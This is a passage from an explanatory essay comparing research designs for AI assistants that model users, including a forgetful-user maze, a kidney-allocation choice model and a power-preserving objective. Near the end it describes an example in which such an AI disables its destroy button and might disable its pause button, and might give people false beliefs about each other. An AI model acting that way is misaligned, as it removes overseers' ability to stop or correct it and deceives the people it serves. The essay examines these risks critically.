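### Asking a predictor about the colleague

A model like Centaur could predict the colleague's next snack very well from a record of her past ones, but that alone wouldn't help the assistant work out whether she takes crisps out of habit or because she prefers them. Even a perfect predictor would give us only her policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes we know.

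But the assistant could apply the model to situations that haven't happened. If the model could predict that she would mostly take fruit once the office moved the snacks, the assistant would have good evidence of a habit without moving them. The assistant would still have to assume that people tend to choose what they want once a habit no longer gets in the way.

We have least reason to trust Centaur on this kind of question. It still predicted well when the experiment was changed to involve magic carpets or a third option, but those changes left most of the experiment the same. After a reversal, it sometimes kept choosing the old option, and its predictions can depend largely on what a person did last. Psych-101 also contains little information about individuals, such as their age or personality, and most of its participants come from rich Western countries. A model given a record of the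 colleague taking crisps every day might simply predict crisps again, and the assistant would take this as evidence that she preferred them.

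## AI assistants with detailed and with minimal models of their users

Designers can respond to this problem by giving the assistant a more detailed model of the colleague, one that covers what she remembers and how she compares the snacks as well as which ones she takes. Or they can do the opposite and build an assistant that never forms a view about what she wants.

Much of the work on detailed models uses computational rationality, the idea that people do about as well as they can with limited memory, attention and computing power. On this view, someone who looks for her phone in three wrong rooms may be searching sensibly, given what she remembers, whereas a model based on noisy rationality would treat the same search as random error.

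We could excuse almost any mistake by inventing a suitable limit, so researchers have to specify the limits and check what follows from them. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, did this with 340 people who tried to predict an AI system's judgements about wine and mushrooms from explanations of how it worked. In their model, people choose a way of reasoning by trading off the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes. Over 27,600 trials, the model fitted people's answers better than simple machine-learning models did. They didn't compare it with a large predictor such as Centaur, which might have been harder to beat.

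### A user who forgets

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applies computational rationality to memory. It models a user who chooses well given her beliefs, though these rest on memories that may have faded.

The simulated user walks through a T-shaped maze. She sees an object, such as a ball, in a room at the bottom, then has to go to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At every step, she loses each of her memories of the object with probability θ. If θ is 0.4, the memory of a single look survives three steps with probability 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. If she stays one step longer and looks twice, the chance that at least one memory survives the walk is 1 − (1 − 0.6³)(1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.32. So a forgetful user has a reason to stay longer, although she gets a smaller reward if she succeeds later.

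The researchers used reinforcement learning to find a good policy for each of 11 values of θ. With a perfect memory, the user glanced at the object once and left. At θ = 0.4 she looked for longer, and at θ = 0.7 she set off, forgot what she had seen and went back to check. With no memory at all, she guessed without looking. An observer who assumed that everyone has a perfect memory would think most of these users were behaving foolishly.

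The assistant knows the maze, the user's goal and how memories fade, but not her value of θ. It considers many values, and for each one simulates many versions of what she might now remember. Whenever she acts, it gives more weight to the versions that made her action likely. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for 0.1 and 0.7, and she turns back. If a user with θ = 0.1 would do that 5% of the time and one with θ = 0.7 would do it 40% of the time, the probability of 0.7 rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%.

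After 100 steps, the average error in the assistant's estimate of θ was about 0.009. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. Some memory limits produce similar behaviour, so when the true value was 0.4 the assistant wavered for a while between 0.4 and 0.6.

The assistant could stay silent, remind the user of what she had seen for a small penalty, or tell her where to go for a larger one. It learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or less. Between 0.4 and 0.8 it gave many more hints of both kinds, often just before the user had to choose an arm. At 0.9 and above it relied more on telling users where to go, because they would forget a reminder almost immediately. An as-if model that only predicted wrong turns would give the assistant no basis for choosing between a reminder and an instruction.

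But the simulated users forgot things in the way the assistant assumed. The experiment shows that the assistant can find the right number when everything else in its model is correct, which is the easy case. If a real user went back because she liked looking at the ball, the assistant would conclude that she was forgetful. The researchers also programmed the simulated users to always believe reminders and to follow instructions only when they were unsure enough.

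Zhu and colleagues call these behaviours intuitively plausible, but they didn't compare them with people's. That comparison would be useful because researchers can evidently misjudge what a person would do. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks about subjects such as irony and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time.

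### Choosing who gets a kidney

Other researchers model how people compare options. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. People may care how an AI system reaches such a decision as well as what it decides. A participant in an earlier study worried that these systems "don't think like a human".

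Their model has two stages. The person first edits each feature of a patient, for instance by treating the number of dependents as simply "some" or "none". She then adds up the edited features and compares the totals:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)])

Here hᵢ is the editing rule for feature i, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability.

Suppose patient A has two dependents and has two alcoholic drinks a day, while patient B has one dependent and doesn't drink. A standard linear model might add 0.6 points for each dependent and subtract 0.1 for each daily drink, so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6. If the person choosing between them instead gives 1 point for having any dependents, B scores 1.0 and A scores 0.8, and with the usual choice of σ she picks B about 55% of the time.

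Cousins and colleagues derive this form from assumptions about how comparisons fit together:

- Showing the patients in the opposite order doesn't affect the choice.
- The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C.
- For any patient, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there could be another patient against whom the person would choose the first with that probability.
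- The effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

They can relax the last assumption to let one feature affect how the person treats the others.

The researchers fitted the model to existing data from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, who had judged pairs of imaginary patients over ten days. After cleaning, the data contained an average of about 383 choices per person in one study and 330 in the other. For each person, they searched for the editing rules that best predicted 70% of that person's choices. They required each rule to run in one direction, so that having more dependents couldn't help a patient up to a point and then count against the patient beyond it. They then tested the model on the remaining 30% of choices, and also on five simulated people whose rules they had written.

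| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression, a standard linear method. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer it, so its advantage has to lie in what we can learn from it about each person. One participant seemed to ignore patients' crimes, to treat one dependent much like two, and to consider the extra years of life from a transplant only when a patient had no dependents. Logistic regression captured the first pattern but not the other two. Nobody knows whether the participant really thought this way, because the only evidence is their choices.

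The simulated people are a better test of this, because the researchers knew their rules. The model recovered several of those rules, including one that gave a patient an extra point for waiting more than six years. It predicted four of the five simulated people better than logistic regression or the neural network did. The exception was a simulated person who chose whichever patient was favoured by more features.

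That exception is revealing, because people report using such counts in these decisions. As we saw with the car buyer, counting can lead to circular choices. The two-stage model can't represent such choices because it gives each patient a single total, so "cognitively faithful" seems a little too generous. Cousins and colleagues accept that people sometimes break their assumptions, which they say describe the process a person would ideally follow. They leave open whether an AI system should copy that process or the one the person actually uses. Someone who found her own choices were circular might well want the system to follow the ideal.

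### An assistant that doesn't estimate what people want

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that protects people's power to pursue many possible goals and never estimates which goals they actually have. A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the colleague has a piece of fruit. For each possible goal g, the AI estimates C(g), the probability that she would reach it if it were her goal, with a discount for delay. Her power, measured in bits, is

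I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Squaring favours goals that she can reach reliably. If she can get either of two drinks for certain, her power is log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. If there are four drinks, but she has only an even chance of getting whichever one she wants, her power is log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The exponent could be any number above 1, but they give reasons for choosing 2.

Suppose the colleague reaches for the crisps out of habit 60% of the time, and otherwise takes whatever she wants. If she wanted crisps, she would always get them, and if she wanted fruit, she would get it 40% of the time. The assistant can leave the snacks where they are, order only fruit, or move the snacks, which breaks the habit:

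| Action | C(crisps) | C(fruit) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the snacks | 1 | 0.4 | 0.21 bits |
| Order only fruit | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Move the snacks | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

So the assistant moves the snacks. This also suits the man at the next desk, who prefers crisps, and the assistant doesn't need to find out which of the two has a habit. But it wouldn't get rid of the crisps without being asked, even if the colleague would thank it.

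The AI also has to weigh one person's power against another's. In the proposal, someone with I bits of power adds 2^(−ξI) to a total that the AI tries to keep low. If ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Taking away one person's last choice raises her share to 1, so no gain to the other person can make up for it. But a large enough gain to two other people could outweigh her loss, unless designers raised ξ to about 1.6.

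An assistant that protects only its user's power has no such safeguard. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) presents a simulated environment for studying this problem, in which an assistant increases a user's power without knowing the user's goals or a bystander's.

### A model of people chosen for its incentives

To calculate C(g), the AI needs to know what a person would do if g were her goal. In Heitzig and Potham's example, she sometimes acts from habit, which includes following social norms, and is otherwise noisily rational. They choose this simple model to give the AI the right incentives, and don't claim that it describes the mind accurately.

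An earlier version of the proposal, Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), goes further. The AI assumes that people plan as though it will do the worst thing its commitments allow. They write that this assumption is meant to encourage the AI to make commitments, and is "not for realism". Suppose a machine has two unlabelled buttons. A person who expected the worst would see no point in pressing either. If the AI labels them "coffee" and "tea" and commits itself to the labels, her estimated power rises whichever drink she wants.

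Here the designers choose a model of one agent for its effect on another. That is reasonable when the worst result of an inaccurate model is a few unnecessary labels.

The 2026 paper derives several other kinds of behaviour from small mathematical examples, including how many options an AI would offer. Suppose a noisily rational colleague has a β of 2, and getting the snack she wants is worth 1 to her and any other snack 0. With k snacks on offer, she gets the one she wants with probability e² / (e² + k − 1). The sum inside the logarithm is then 1.55 for two snacks, 2.13 for six and 1.57 for twenty. The AI would therefore offer about six, because she would make too many mistakes with a longer menu. An older measure of empowerment ignores such mistakes, so it would always be higher with more options.

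In another example, the AI decides how often to ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%, the AI asks once and then obeys. The chance that people get what they wanted, discounted for delay, is then 0.964, compared with 0.891 if the AI obeys at once and 0.958 if it asks twice.

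The only experiment is in the 2025 paper. A robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who was behind a locked door and wanted to reach a square on the other side. The robot didn't know which square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help, though opening the door would have helped with almost any goal she could have had.

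### What the minimal design still assumes

The design is minimal only about what people want. Someone still has to provide a model of how the world works, a list of possible goals, and an account of how people with each goal behave.

The list of goals can distort the result. If it includes twelve flavours of crisps but only one entry for fruit, stocking every flavour will seem to give the colleague far more power than adding fruit. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal. But then the result depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states. This resembles Steiner's worry about levels of description, but it concerns the goals the colleague could have rather than the one she has.

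The minimal assistant still faces part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it needs an account of behaviour. It doesn't need the reward, but it does need the planner, and people's behaviour alone reveals neither. Researchers could learn the planner from people whose goals they already know. Heitzig and Potham expect that general statistics about people's goals will mostly be enough to build the list of goals, without data about each individual. But these statistics wouldn't reveal one colleague's habit of taking crisps.

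*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a different way to avoid estimating goals, in which a writing and coding assistant fills in only predictable text. The assistant writes the longest continuation whose total probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the running products are 0.90, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.39, so the assistant writes three words and leaves the rest to the person. This is meant to let the person skip the routine parts and concentrate on the real decisions. The assistant still depends on a good predictor of what people write, and what someone predictably writes may also be a bad habit.

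### Comparing the designs

No experiment has compared these designs on the same task. They also start from different information, because Zhu and colleagues assume that the assistant knows the user's goal, an assumption Heitzig and Potham want to avoid.

| | Forgetful user | Kidney choices | Preserving power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data about the person | Up to 100 observed steps | About 330 to 380 choices | None about her actual goals |
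| What designers supply | Her goal, the task and how memory fades | The features and the general form of the rules | Possible goals, a model of the world and how people pursue each goal |
| Computation | Policies trained in advance, then quick updates | A laptop | Exact calculation only in small worlds |
| Evidence | Simulated users | Real and simulated people | One simulated person and mathematical examples |

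In the first two columns, the figures for data and computation come from experiments. For the power-preserving design, Heitzig and Potham leave methods for larger worlds to a later paper, so nobody yet knows what resources it would need to run in an ordinary office.

Our claims about unfamiliar situations rest on argument. If the colleague really has a poor memory, it should affect her in a new task too, whereas a record of her past choices might not help there. The assistant would still have to work out how someone with her memory would behave in that task. The kidney model passed its tests on new pairs of patients, but those patients were described by the same features as before. If hospitals added the patient's age, the model would have no editing rule for it. The power-preserving design should cope well with a new goal because it never relied on the old one, but it could go wrong if its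 model of the world didn't fit the new situation.

The kidney model looks the easiest for a user to correct. It can show her each editing rule as a small graph, and she might object that a second dependent does matter to her. Nobody has yet tested whether people understand these graphs. In the wine and mushroom study, Rawshan and colleagues found that people were better at predicting the AI's decision than at working out which change would alter it, which a user would need to do to correct a model. The forgetful user has a different problem, since she may not know what she has forgotten. With the power-preserving design, a user can give orders without having to correct any estimate of her wishes, but the AI's assumptions about how she behaves may be hard for her to see.

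Those assumptions could matter a great deal. In one of the mathematical examples, the AI can disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. It usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the AI's help. In a version where a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without, the AI keeps the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. An AI that overestimated how often people press the pause button would disable it. By comparison, an assistant that overestimates someone's forgetfulness gives her a reminder she doesn't need, and an error in the kidney model could send a kidney to the wrong patient.

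Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might give people false beliefs about each other if this increased their total power. They propose limiting how strongly the AI pursues its objective and call for independent researchers to look for failures. These precautions are sensible, but they don't replace an accurate estimate of how people use the pause button. Designers could put that button beyond the AI's control, and then its safety would no longer depend on the model.

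They also suggest a middle course, in which the AI starts with equal weights on all goals and changes them as it learns about the person. Suppose the assistant becomes 90% confident that the colleague wants fruit. Each action's score is then the weighted sum of the squared probabilities. Leaving the snacks alone scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.16 ≈ 0.24, ordering only fruit scores 0.9, and moving the snacks scores 1. The assistant would still prefer to move the snacks. If it couldn't, it would order only fruit, whereas with equal weights it would have left the crisps where they were. But to become 90% confident, it would have to infer what she wants from what she does, and for that it would again need to know about her habit.
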